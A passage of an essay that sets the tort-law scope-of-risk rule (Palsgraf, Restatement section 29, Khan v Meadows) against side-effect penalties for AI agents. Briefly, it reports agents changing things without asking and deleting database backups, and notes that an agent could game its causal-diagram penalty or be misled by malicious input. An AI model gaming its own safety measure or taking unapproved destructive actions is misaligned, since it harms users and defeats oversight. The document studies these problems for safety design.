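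The rule is harder to apply outside statutes. When judges interpret a statute's purpose, they can try to be faithful to the legislature that passed it. Zipursky, in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that judges have no such authority to follow when the only rule is to take reasonable care, so they have to supply the purpose themselves.

### The explosion at East New York station

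On 24 August 1924, Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train on a Long Island Railroad platform in Brooklyn. Another train began to leave, and two men ran to catch it. One got on easily. The other, who was carrying a package wrapped in newspaper, jumped aboard and seemed about to fall. A guard on the train, who had held the door open, reached out to pull him in, and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind.

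The package fell onto the rails, and the fireworks inside it exploded. Either the blast or the panicking crowd knocked over a tall coin-operated scale, which hit Palsgraf. She had bruises and shock, and several days later she developed a stammer that she still had at the trial in 1927. The jury awarded her $6,000, and an intermediate appeals court upheld the award three to two. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court reversed four to three and dismissed her claim.

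Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, argued that people who sue for negligence must show a wrong to themselves, and that carelessness toward one person does not automatically wrong everyone it hurts. Whether conduct wrongs someone depends on the dangers that a careful observer would have noticed. In his words, "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Nothing about the package suggested that it could explode, so even if the guards were careless with the passenger and his parcel, they were not careless toward a woman standing some distance away. Cardozo thought she was trying to base her claim on a wrong to somebody else.

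He therefore treated the case as a matter of duty and called the law of causation "foreign to the case before us." This affects who decides the case, because judges rule on whether a duty exists, while juries normally decide whether someone was careless. A judge who finds no duty can reject a claim that a jury has accepted.

Cardozo decided less than Bingham had proposed. He held that a plaintiff must be among the people the conduct foreseeably endangered, but he left open whether the harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. He assumed, without deciding, that someone who was negligent toward the plaintiff might be liable for every consequence, however extraordinary.

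Cardozo's account of the facts also favored the railroad by putting the scale at the other end of the platform, which the trial record did not support. When Palsgraf's lawyer objected, the court replied that even if she had been closer, nobody could have foreseen her injury because the package was not known to contain explosives.

Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, finds a more serious omission. Cardozo mentioned that the guard held the door of a moving train open for the two men but then concentrated on the help they gave the second man. Holding the door open could reasonably count as negligence alone. It also encouraged people to run along a crowded platform, and one witness testified that one of the men had hit her on his way to the train. If holding the door was the negligent act, it endangered people on the platform, among others, although a falling scale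 was still an unusual way for one of them to be hurt.

Judge William Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable dangers. In his view, driving down Broadway at high speed is wrong whether or not an accident follows. If someone gets hurt, the driver has wronged that person, even if nobody would have expected the harm to reach them.

Andrews still needed a limit, and he used proximate cause, which he described as "practical politics" instead of logic. He listed considerations for a court to weigh:

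- whether a natural and continuous sequence connects the act to the harm
- whether the act was a substantial factor in producing the harm
- whether the connection is direct, without too many intervening causes
- whether the act was likely to produce such a result, or a prudent person could have foreseen it
- how far apart the act and the harm are in time and space

Andrews gave no weights for these factors. In one of his examples, a chauffeur carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite. The explosion startles a nursemaid ten blocks away, who drops a baby. Andrews expected everyone to agree that the chauffeur would not have to pay for the baby's injury. He thought this was because the injury was not a proximate result of the collision, whereas under Cardozo's approach the chauffeur would have had no duty to the baby.

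Palsgraf's case seemed easy to Andrews. She was perhaps 25 or 30 feet from the explosion, her injury followed at once, and an explosion could be expected to injure people that close. But as Wright notes, Andrews looked for intervening causes only after the explosion. If he had started when the guards let the men board, he would also have had to consider how unusual it was for a passenger to carry hidden fireworks. The outcome under his factors therefore depends on where the count of intervening causes begins, as it did under the New York fire rule in *Ryan*.

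### The two steps of section 29

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts can adopt or ignore. Its first two Restatements of tort law included versions of the scope-of-risk rule as a limit on duty. The Restatement (Third) moved the rule to proximate cause, which it renamed "scope of liability." Section 29 limits liability to physical harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious."

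Under the official commentary, a court applying the scope-of-risk rule should first consider all the harms that the conduct risked and that a jury could treat as a reason for calling the conduct tortious. It should then decide whether a reasonable jury could find the plaintiff's harm among them.

The standard example is a father who gives his child a loaded gun, which she drops on someone's foot. Giving her the gun was careless because she might fire it. The foot injury did not come from that risk, so the father is not liable for it. As Zipursky notes, an unloaded gun could have done the same damage. The example also shows how this rule differs from the foreseeability test in *The Wagon Mound*, because anyone could foresee that a child might drop a heavy object.

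The first step includes only risks that a reasonable person would have taken into account. This can be hard to see in the Restatement, which uses "risk" more broadly in its duty rules. Stapleton explains in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* that, under those rules, a person can create a risk that nobody could have discovered at the time, for example by infecting someone by touch in 1609. Such a risk cannot make the contact careless, so it does not belong on the list.

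The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29 in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew the top of the trampoline onto the road. Charles Thompson was driving by and swerved to avoid it, lost control and rolled his car.

The lower courts ruled for the couple without a trial, but the Iowa Supreme Court sent the case back. A jury could find that the couple should have known that strong winds sometimes occur in Iowa in September and could carry loose parts into the road. That danger to drivers would be a reason for calling their conduct careless, so it was easy to see a driver's crash while avoiding the trampoline as an instance of the same risk.

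The court also stopped using foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, as the Restatement recommends. The drafters wanted to keep judges from taking cases away from juries by ruling that there was no duty because the harm was unforeseeable. This departed from ordinary practice. In 2009 Zipursky counted 47 states, including Iowa, whose courts gave foreseeability a significant role in duty.

### How broadly to describe the risk

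*United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949) shows how much depends on the wording of the list of risks. A young employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran from the machine to the heater, caught fire and ran back. The gasoline vapor exploded and killed the employee, and the Mississippi Supreme Court upheld a verdict against his employer.

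Using gasoline near an open flame is careless because vapor can ignite and burn someone, and the death is an instance of that risk. What happened also fits a narrower description, in which a burning rat carries the flame to the machine. That risk is so small that nobody would take a precaution against it, so the employer escapes liability if the court uses the narrower description.

Hurd and Moore argue that no fact about the accident makes one description of the risk the correct one. In one of their examples, someone carelessly winds another person's antique clock too tight. A passing driver sees this through the window, gets distracted and hits the clock owner's parked car. Each description in the table accurately states what the careless winding risked.

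| Description of the risk | Does it include the damage to the car? |
|---|---|
| Harm to someone | Yes |
| Harm to the clock's owner | Yes |
| Damage to the owner's property | Yes |
| Damage to the clock | No |
| A broken spring in the clock | No |

*Palsgraf* has the same difficulty. "Damage to a passenger's parcel" excludes her injury, and "injury to people near a carelessly boarded train" includes it.

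Courts usually describe a harm by its general mechanism, such as burning or poisoning, and ignore the particular sequence of events that led to it. This puts the rat case within the risk, because the death resulted from a gasoline fire. It probably excludes the damaged car, because the risk to traffic isn't what makes overwinding a clock careless. Wright warns, however, that the line between a mechanism and a sequence of events is thin and easy to manipulate. The Restatement's commentary leaves disputed cases to the jury's common sense.

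Hurd and Moore reject three more principled solutions. One is for a court to use the description most people would give, such as "a dog bite" for the risk of letting a fierce dog run loose. But people may not agree on a description, and a popular one has no particular moral authority, because what most people do can itself be careless. Another is for a court to choose the description that makes the right person pay. But the court would then need to know who should pay before applying the rule, which would make the rule useless.

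The third solution is to have legislatures or courts list the forbidden risks in advance. This would work like the statute in *Gorris*, but detailed rules fit unexpected situations badly. The U.S. Supreme Court once suggested that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming should stop and get out to look. Cardozo later explained in another case that this could be futile and even dangerous, because a hidden train might arrive by the time the driver had returned to the car and started it.

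These objections are strongest if we expect the rule to decide cases mechanically. They are weaker in cases such as the loaded gun, where hardly anyone would describe the danger as a crushed foot. But even there, people applying the rule rely on a shared sense of what the precaution is for, which the rule itself doesn't supply.

### Negligence as a sum of risks

Hurd and Moore's other conceptual objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the descriptions. It starts from a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about whether the owner of a barge should have kept an attendant on board. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

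B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Hand wrote as if there were one harm to consider. An unattended barge can sink, hit another ship, catch fire or attract thieves, so the comparison should be

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + P₃L₃ + …

Every risk that the precaution would reduce belongs on the right-hand side. If one of those risks results in harm, it was part of the total that made the conduct negligent, so the scope-of-risk rule would exclude nothing.

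To avoid this result, a defender has to explain why only some of the risks in the sum count. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would remove three equal risks. The table shows three possible expected losses for each risk. Omitting the precaution is negligent in every row.

| Each risk | Total | Is one risk enough to justify the precaution? | Is each risk needed to justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | No | Yes |
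| 12 | 36 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 18 | No | No |

One option is to count only risks that would justify the precaution by themselves. This gives the result in *Gorris* if disease alone justified the cost of pens and drowning alone did not. But it excludes every harm in the first and third rows. Hurd and Moore imagine a mother driving children at 65 miles an hour while repeatedly looking away to change cassettes. The risks to the children, other drivers, hitchhikers and animals may each be too small to justify pulling over, even though together they justify it. If she hits another car, hardly anyone would excuse her because the risk to other drivers was small.

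A test that counts only risks needed for the total to exceed the cost fails in the second row, where the conduct is most dangerous. A test that also counts risks sufficient on their own still leaves out the third row. Firing several stones from a slingshot into a crowd may belong in that row, because the risk to any one person is small and isn't needed to make the act careless.

A more complicated rule handles all three rows. Under this rule, a risk counts if it is a necessary part of some group of risks that together justify the precaution. In the third row, any two risks form such a group. The rule still excludes a small risk alongside a very large one, and Hurd and Moore think this is unfair.

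To put numbers on their comparison, suppose the precaution costs 5.5. Ann creates one risk of 5 and fifteen risks of 1, while Ben creates one risk of 15 and five risks of 1, so each creates a total risk of 20. Each of Ann's small risks counts because adding it to her large one makes 6, which is more than the precaution costs. None of Ben's small risks counts, because his large one exceeds 5.5 without them and together they come to only 5. If the same small risk materializes for both, Ann pays damages and Ben doesn't, simply because Ben also created a danger large enough by itself to require the precaution.

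A court could instead ignore any risk below a fixed probability, but that is a foreseeability test. Hurd and Moore conclude that no version of the list works. Their argument does show that arithmetic alone cannot identify "the risks that made the conduct tortious," but it leaves open the possibility of basing the list on the reasons people have for a precaution. A fence around a swimming pool keeps out both children and leaves, and a complete sum of its benefits would include both, but most people would readily say that the fence is required to keep out children.

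### Blameworthy people who do not pay

Even if the rule were coherent, Hurd and Moore would object that it lets people avoid paying for harm they culpably caused. They rely on Judge Friendly's opinion in *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). Ice had pushed a badly tied ship loose from its dock. The ship knocked another one free, and the two jammed a drawbridge and caused flooding for miles. Friendly argued that if a large risk of small damage already required care, a small risk of greater damage should make the careless party more blameworthy rather than limit its liability.

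Hurd and Moore add an argument about cost. Suppose that pens in *Gorris* cost 10, and that without them the expected loss is 15 from disease and 3 from drowning. The shipowner should install pens because of the disease alone, and the pens would then protect the sheep from the sea at no extra cost. The owner therefore had no justification for taking even the small risk of drowning, yet the farmer bears that loss.

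In this example the rule does little harm to incentives, because an owner who must pay for disease already saves money by installing pens. In the first and third rows of the earlier table, by contrast, an owner who paid only for risks that were sufficient by themselves would pay nothing and have no reason to take the precaution. The rule is most likely to create bad incentives when a precaution is worthwhile because it prevents many small harms.

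Friendly also limited his argument to further damage that resembled the expected damage, had the same physical cause and affected the same group of people. A court could accept that argument and still reject the claim for the drowned sheep. Hurd and Moore go further and would hold the owner of a loose dog liable if it buried a neighbor's Ming vase, because the danger of bites and trampling was already reason enough to restrain the dog.

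A defender can answer with a case in which every risk is tiny. A driver might have a heart attack, a bee might sting him, or a seagull might bounce off the roof of his car and hit an old lady. Suppose that hundreds of such risks together outweigh the benefit of the trip, and the seagull hits the lady. It seems strange to make the driver pay for her injury because a bee might have stung him. Hurd and Moore respond that the sum may include only risks that the driver could have assessed in advance. That makes such cases rarer, but a driver who could have assessed all those small risks would still have to pay for her injury.

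### Replies to the critics

Zipursky defends the rule but thinks the Restatement's drafters failed to justify it. They said the rule limits liability by reference to the reasons for imposing liability, and conceded that this had "a mildly uncomfortable conclusory aspect." The goal of compensation does not support the rule, since victims whose harms fall outside it need money just as much. The drafters themselves saw little support for it in deterrence, except possibly through lower administrative costs. There is at least a fairness argument for the foreseeability test.

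His own justification depends on what counts as the wrong in negligence. Tort law, he argues, gives people a way to seek redress from those who have wrongfully injured them. The wrong is carelessly injuring a particular person, so careless conduct alone is not enough. A defendant who was not careless in failing to guard against an injury like the plaintiff's did not wrongfully injure her. He thinks Hurd and Moore are mistaken because they treat negligence as one sum of all the risks, regardless of who faces them and what might happen.

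This answers the objection that every harm is within the risk, because each plaintiff must show carelessness about her own kind of injury. But it makes the slingshot case harder, because nobody has a claim if each person in the crowd may cite only the small risk to herself. Wright raises a similar problem for Cardozo, since the danger a speeding driver poses to any one motorist is usually too small to make speeding careless. The Restatements avoid this by counting the risks to a whole class of people, and Wright asks why a plaintiff outside the class should not also be able to rely on the danger to those inside it.

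Zipursky could reply that members of a class face the same kind of danger and outsiders do not. But a court would then have to decide how wide the class is and what counts as the same kind of danger, which raises the problem of description again.

Hurd and Moore classify Wright as a supporter of the scope-of-risk rule. Wright says they misread him. He rejects the rule, arguing that its many exceptions, such as the thin-skull rule and the rescue doctrine, show that the underlying idea is wrong.

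He replaces the rule with two others. The first, a rule about factual cause, requires that the feature that made the conduct wrongful contributed to the injury. In the loaded-gun example, the claim fails before proximate cause comes up, because the gun being loaded did not contribute to the crushed foot.

A variation shows how Wright's test differs from matching harms to risks. A hands a loaded pistol to a boy, who drops it on D's foot. The pain makes D pull the trigger of his own pistol, which wounds C. Read literally, the scope-of-risk rule makes A liable, because C was among the people A endangered and a gunshot wound is the kind of harm A risked. But A's pistol never fired, and C would have been shot even if it had been empty. Wright's test therefore excludes the claim, which seems right.

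His second rule limits liability to injuries that occur while one of the foreseeable dangers is still unfolding, but the injury does not have to match a description of the expected harm. He illustrates the difference with *In re Guardian Casualty Co.*, a New York case decided in 1938, ten years after *Palsgraf*. Two careless drivers collided, and one of the cars hit a building and became wedged among loosened stones. About twenty minutes later, as people tried to remove the car, a stone fell and killed a woman who had come down to see the damage and was standing about twenty feet away.

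The courts held the drivers liable, and the intermediate court's majority did not mention *Palsgraf*. Careful driving is not normally a precaution against falling masonry, so a literal matching test would probably have excluded liability for the death. Under Wright's rule, the collision was the expected danger, and it was still in progress while the car held the stone in place.

The rule avoids some arguments about how to describe the injury, but it requires courts to judge when a danger has ended. Two of the intermediate court's judges thought the accident was over once both cars had stopped. Wright thinks they misapplied his rule. Hurd and Moore also argue that their conceptual objections apply to his first test, because a court must identify the wrongful feature of the conduct before it can ask whether that feature caused the harm.

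### The British question of what the duty was for

British courts apply a related rule to professional advice, asking what the adviser's duty was meant to protect against. In a 1996 case about careless property valuations, Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor carelessly tells him it is fit, so he goes on an expedition he would have skipped had he known the truth, and an avalanche injures him. Although the bad advice is a but-for cause of the injury, the doctor isn't liable, because the avalanche had nothing to do with the knee.

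Lord Hoffmann's test is whether the loss would still have occurred if the advice had been correct. If the mountaineer's knee had been fit, he would still have gone on the expedition and the avalanche would still have hit him, so the loss did not result from what was wrong with the advice. This test compares what happened with a world in which the careless advice was true, whereas a but-for test compares it with one in which the doctor gave careful advice.

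*Khan v Meadows* (2021) applied this reasoning to medical advice about pregnancy. Omodele Meadows had a nephew with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting normally, and wanted to know whether she carried the gene. Her doctors ordered a blood test that could show whether she had hemophilia but not whether she was a carrier. Dr. Khan told her that the results were normal. In 2011 she had a son who has both hemophilia and severe autism, which are unrelated. Both sides accepted that she would have had the fetus tested and ended the pregnancy if she had been properly advised.

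The parties also agreed that the extra costs of bringing up her son came to £1.4 million for the hemophilia alone and £9 million for both conditions. The trial judge awarded £9 million because she would not have had the child but for the careless advice. The Court of Appeal reduced the award to £1.4 million, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision.

Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, writing for the majority, separated the purpose of the duty from factual cause. Meadows had consulted the doctors about one specific risk, having a child with hemophilia. The costs of autism were outside that purpose, even though she would have avoided them with proper advice. The counterfactual test led to the same result. If the advice had been true and she had not carried the gene, her son would have been born without hemophilia but with autism. The limit therefore excluded £7.6 million,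 about 84% of the loss recoverable under factual cause alone.

The problem of description was easier to solve here because Meadows had asked a specific question, whereas nobody had told the guards in *Palsgraf* which dangers to prevent. But the result still depends on how a court understands the request. In *Parkinson v St James* (2001), surgeons carelessly performed an operation meant to prevent a mother from becoming pregnant again, and she later had a disabled child. The Court of Appeal let her recover the extra costs of the disability, although she had not asked the surgeons to prevent that condition.

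## Applying the scope-of-risk rule to a side-effect penalty

No existing side-effect penalty applies the scope-of-risk rule directly, but a designer could construct one from parts of existing methods. The designer would attach a list of risks to each type of action and count an effect only if it belongs to a type of harm on that list:

penalty(a) = sum over effects e of m(e, L(a)) × rise(e) × loss(e)

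L(a) is the list of effect types for action a, such as "lost data" for deleting a file or "interrupted service" for restarting a server. The matching term m is 1 if effect e belongs to a listed type and 0 otherwise. The rise is P(e given a) − P(e given the baseline), or zero if the action makes the effect less likely. The loss is how bad the effect would be.

If m is always 1, the formula gives the total expected added loss (14.8 in the server example), and only the list limits which harms count. Harm from a slow poison counts in full if poisoning is on the list, and a small chance of a listed harm counts in proportion to that chance. If theft is the listed risk, as it was for the decorator who left the door unlocked, the loss counts even though the thief chose freely to steal.

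Under section 29 of the Restatement, a court takes the list of risks from whatever made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A side-effect penalty also applies to careful actions, which breach no duty, so designers have to ask instead which risks would lead a careful person to take precautions before this type of action. They could answer using their own judgment, other people's judgments, or the purpose of the task.

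### Lists written by designers

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compiles a list of this sort for databases from real incidents and earlier tests. It contains 22 mistakes in ten classes, including mass deletion, delayed damage and the creation of an administrator account. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses five much broader categories for agents that operate a desktop computer: availability, money, data integrity, security and deliberate misuse. Both lists were meant for testing agents, but either could be a starting point for L(a).

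Databases are a favorable case because engineers have decades of experience with how they fail. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. They think designers cannot anticipate every such harm, and a harm missing from L(a) adds nothing to the penalty. Unlike a jury, the designer has to settle the list before any harm occurs.

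Armstrong and Levinstein chose their millions of coarse variables to detect an AI's power, so the list doesn't get around this problem, even though nobody has to predict particular harms. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of an AI whose search for a cancer cure warms the surface of Venus by one degree. Most people would accept that in exchange for the cure, so a list of harms would give the temperature of Venus very little weight, but a measure of low impact would give it enormous weight because only an extremely powerful AI could change it. A designer who wants to detect harm has to choose and weight variables by what people care about.

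### Lists of permitted changes

In 2018 Turner proposed the reverse, which he called whitelisting. It penalizes every change that is not on a list of permitted ones. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates what each one is. People show it examples of acceptable changes, such as videos. If the agent's action lowers the probability that an object is a vase by 0.8 and raises the probability that it is a pile of shards by 0.8, the penalty is proportional to that shift, unless "vase to shards" is on the list. Each entry permits a change in one direction only, so an agent allowed to repair vases is still penalized for breaking them.

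Turner compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting agent in 100 random gridworlds, each no larger than five squares by five. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent, with moderate noise in its perception, finished every level without breaking any objects.

An agent can cause any harm left off a risk list without penalty, whereas an omission from a whitelist makes it avoid a harmless action or do its task less efficiently, which is usually the less serious mistake. But Turner's whitelist covers only changes in what objects are. He pointed out that an agent could wipe a hard drive with a magnet at no penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. The whitelist also wouldn't penalize the leak in the server example, since a patient's record is the same document after the wrong person has read it.

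Office software makes permitted changes easier to define, because a program can record every one the agent makes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines collateral damage as a set difference:

collateral damage = changes made − (changes the user authorized + routine bookkeeping)

A user who asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series has authorized that cancellation but not cancelling the whole series. The researchers call this boundary an auditable default and don't claim that it is right for everyone. The default covers only the agent's own changes. If an authorized cancellation makes a client miss a deadline, the missed deadline doesn't count as a side effect, although such consequences may be the main reason to be careful with calendars.

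### Asking people what may change

A designer who cannot write a complete list can let the agent ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent sorts these into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

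In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two other routes go through the same door, and each requires moving a different box. A longer route requires only opening that door. The building has a carpet, three boxes and three doors, but the robot needs to consider asking about only four of these seven features, because its best route never changes the third box or the other two doors, whatever the user permits.

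If the robot may ask the user only one question, about at most k features, it has to choose which features to include. For each possible question, the method finds the case where that question falls furthest short of the best alternative, then picks the question for which this shortfall is smallest. In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each, its questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search in every case compared, and it needed far less computation.

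That method was designed to improve on a route the robot already knows to be safe. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers robots that start without one and want to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose two routes both cross the same carpet, which the user will allow with probability 0.5. Each also goes through a door of its own, which the user will allow with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the carpet first, it needs

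1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

questions on average, because a "no" settles the matter at once. If it starts with a door because a "yes" is more likely there, it needs 2.24.

Asking the user resolves some of the uncertainty about how to describe a risk, much as Omodele Meadows's specific question to her doctors did in *Khan v Meadows*. But Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that permissions are independent, and acknowledge that real ones may not be. For example, a user might allow open interior doors only while the outside door is shut. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that answers can be hard to get, biased or late, and that the features the agent uses to represent the world may not match the way the user thinks about it.

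The questions are also about changes, whereas L(a) requires the reasons for caution. A server operator who says the agent may delete the logs might not have thought about the clinic. Current agents also often don't ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* told models to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on its 45 ambiguous tasks.

### Effects that follow from success

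The purpose of the task can also supply the list. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen and colleagues used a written test for unintended outcomes that resembles the standard of care in negligence. To count as unintended, an outcome must be nontrivial, not requested by the user, avoidable by a careful and competent agent, and contrary to a normal expectation. Their examples of typically unintended outcomes include removing logs when the task doesn't require it.

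This test relies on the reader's sense of what is normal, and a penalty for language-model agents would have to include that sense somewhere. *LCO* (2026), a method for making such agents safer, treats each step as a trade-off between progress on the task and potential side effects. A risk list would go in the side-effect part of that trade-off.

Another approach is to define which effects are exempt and penalize the rest. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) discusses an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. The AI shouldn't strip nearby houses for materials, but the family's life should change a great deal once they move in. A penalty on all changes gives the AI a reason to build the house and then keep the family out. The paper therefore suggests separating "follow-on effects," which are causally downstream of achieving the goal, from other effects,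 and choosing a plan that has those follow-on effects but few others.

They concede that follow-on effects don't match intended effects exactly. If the house is badly designed and collapses years later, the collapse is a follow-on effect of achieving the goal, but nobody wanted it. The operator also accepts spending money on materials, even though that isn't a follow-on effect. They suggest that the AI ask the operator about both kinds of case.

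Lindner and colleagues proposed a causal graph to prevent bad offsetting, and it already marks the effects that follow from reaching the goal. A designer could use the same graph here by setting m to 0 for every effect that descends from the goal.

A language model could draw the graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language models drew causal diagrams of their own tasks, and agents that used the diagrams behaved more safely in tests. The researchers warn that a model may know too little about some fields to draw a good diagram, and that malicious text in its input could lead to a wrong one. If the diagram determines the penalty, the agent also has an incentive to draw harms downstream of the goal.

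### The cured patient

Medicine is a hard test for these rules because a successful treatment affects everything the patient does afterwards. In the online discussion of Turner's proposal, *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*, Krakovna objected that a whitelist would have to include all the long-term consequences of a cancer cure, such as longer lives, which seemed hard to list. Turner replied that people who survive will break things and cause other changes not on the list. An agent penalized for those changes might cure its patients and then put them in stasis to prevent them.

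Suppose an agent gives a drug to a patient who would otherwise die. A healthy person in this patient's position has a 0.001 chance of causing a serious car crash in the next month, and a crash counts as a loss of 1,000. The drug causes drowsiness, which raises the chance to 0.011. Without the drug, the chance is zero because the patient would be dead.

| Rule | Expected loss from a crash |
|---|---|
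| No limit | 11 |
| Risk list: "poisoning by the drug" | 0 |
| Risk list: "accidents caused by drowsiness" | 10 |
| Exempt everything downstream of recovery | 0 |
| Compare with recovery without the drug | 10 |

Most people would want a result of 10. The ordinary risk of being alive and driving isn't a reason to withhold treatment, but the drowsiness is a reason to warn the patient or choose another drug. The risk list gives this result only if its author thought of drowsiness.

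Exempting everything downstream of recovery exempts too much from the penalty. The patient could not have crashed without recovering, so the crash is downstream of the goal even when drowsiness from the drug caused it. The collapsing house example has the same problem. A designer can correct this by exempting causal paths instead of events, so that the path from recovery to driving is exempt but the path from the drug to drowsiness is not.

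The table's last row has a precedent in Armstrong and Levinstein, who wanted a low-impact AI to be able to give useful stock market advice. They compared worlds in which the advice succeeds with the AI on and with the AI off:

R = max over w of |P(V_w given X and A) − P(V_w given not X and A)|

A is a public announcement that the advice was good. If a random choice among 1,000 stocks replaces the AI's choice when the AI is off, the announcement has a 1/1,000 probability in that case. Success itself then adds nothing to the penalty, because it happens in both cases being compared. Anything else the AI does to bring about that success, such as manipulating the market, can still add to the penalty.

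Lord Hoffmann's test for the mountaineer's knee is similar, since it considers what would have happened if the doctor's advice had been true. For the patient, the equivalent is to consider what would have happened if they had recovered without the drug. This works well if some people recover unaided. If nobody does, the designer has to imagine a miraculous recovery. If only young and healthy people do, they may drive differently from the patients the agent treats.

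### Tasks that never finish

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward in proportion to output. The task is never complete, so its causal graph has no goal state from which to trace descendants. The designer could treat each batch as a separate goal and exempt whatever customers do with the product. But the waste from the reaction isn't an effect of the finished batch, so it would remain in the penalty whether or not it was harmful.

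In their example, the penalty is proportional to the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of waste, of which 8 are toxic, and another produces the same output but releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. The penalty favors the toxic reaction at any weight λ large enough to affect the choice. A risk list that contains only "poisoning" reverses the choice. It doesn't need a goal state because it is attached to the action of releasing waste, but the designer has to know which substances are toxic.

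Both methods are harder to apply to broader tasks. One participant in the whitelisting discussion asked about instructions such as "make money" and "win this war," which an agent cannot carry out without many side effects. Selling customers a product is an acceptable way to make money and defrauding them is not, but the event "customers have less money" is downstream of success in both cases. A risk list would have to include fraud, and the agent would need to be able to recognize it.

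### The server example under three descriptions

In the server example, the goal is free disk space. The later harms result from the missing logs, not the free space, so exempting the goal's descendants leaves the total penalty at 14.8. If the operator had instead told the agent to delete the logs, the deletion would be the goal, everything else would descend from it, and this small change in wording would reduce the total to 0.

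With a risk list, the total depends on how the designer describes the danger of deleting logs. Each description in the table includes the ones to its left.

| Event | Lost records | Disrupted service | Harm to anyone who relies on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the log files (day 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer cannot diagnose a fault (day 6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Booking system fails (day 7) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
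| Clerk releases a patient's record (day 8) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Voter misses a close election (day 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 10.8 | 14.8 |

A seven-day cutoff, a probability threshold of 0.01 and a stop at the clerk each gave 10.8 too, but only because the leak came late, was unlikely and involved a person's choice. The limits would give different results in another chain. If the booking system failed on day 40, the seven-day cutoff would exclude the failure, but the description "disrupted service" would still include it.

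The middle column best fits the reason for keeping logs, since engineers use them to trace faults and keep the service running. If the deleted logs also recorded who had opened each patient's file, preventing and investigating leaks would be another reason to keep them, and the designer should add the 4 for the leak.

Even "lost records" is ambiguous, because it may or may not include backup copies. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models a task that closely resembles this example, in which the database disk is 95% full and the agent must reduce that immediately. In this task and one other, agents deleted a backup copy of the shop's orders. Across all the tasks, the backup was the only thing permanently lost in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss. With the database system MySQL and no separate backups, agents permanently lost protected records in 15% of trials if the copy counts as a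 record and 7% if it doesn't.

### What the designer has to supply

A risk-list penalty needs four kinds of information: the risks for each type of action, a way to decide whether an effect belongs to one of them, the probabilities with and without the action, and a loss for each listed harm. A penalty with no causal limit needs probabilities and losses for every effect. To arrive at 10.8, the designer of the server agent has to assign a loss to lost logs, an undiagnosed fault and a booking failure, but not to a patient's privacy or the result of an election.

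A full account of human values would require much more information, because it would have to rank every state of the world. With 20 two-valued features, there are more than a million states to rank, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method needs at most 20 answers about what the agent may change. It needs so few mostly because it assumes that the features are independent. If permission to change one feature can depend on any one other feature, there are 190 pairs to consider, which is still far fewer than a million, though larger combinations add more. The agent can also skip features that its plans would never change.

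A hospital and a game company could also use the same agent with different lists, and neither would have to settle what matters to people in general. The remaining danger is that a list omits a harm, which the formula would then not penalize. The designer can reduce this danger by combining the two kinds of list, so that the formula penalizes listed risks and exempts permitted changes, and the agent asks about everything else, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does with unknown features. The server agent would then ask before deleting the logs, but the operator would have to know about the clinic to give a good answer.

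## Whether a side-effect penalty needs a causal limit at all

A risk list can omit a serious harm, and every other causal limit also drops part of the expected loss. The designer of the server agent could avoid this by using no limit and subtracting the full expected loss of 14.8. Courts hesitate to make careless people pay for all the harm they cause, partly because of problems that come with lawsuits and damages, but a penalty function involves neither.

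### Lawsuits and all-or-nothing damages

Courts normally make a defendant pay for all of a harm or none of it. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) explains that when nobody can tell whose product hurt which victim, a manufacturer pays in full only if the chance that it caused the injury is above 50%. A manufacturer that sells 40% of a dangerous drug therefore never pays, and has no financial reason to make the drug safer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about the drug DES, California's highest court instead charged each manufacturer a share of every victim's loss in proportion to its share of the market.

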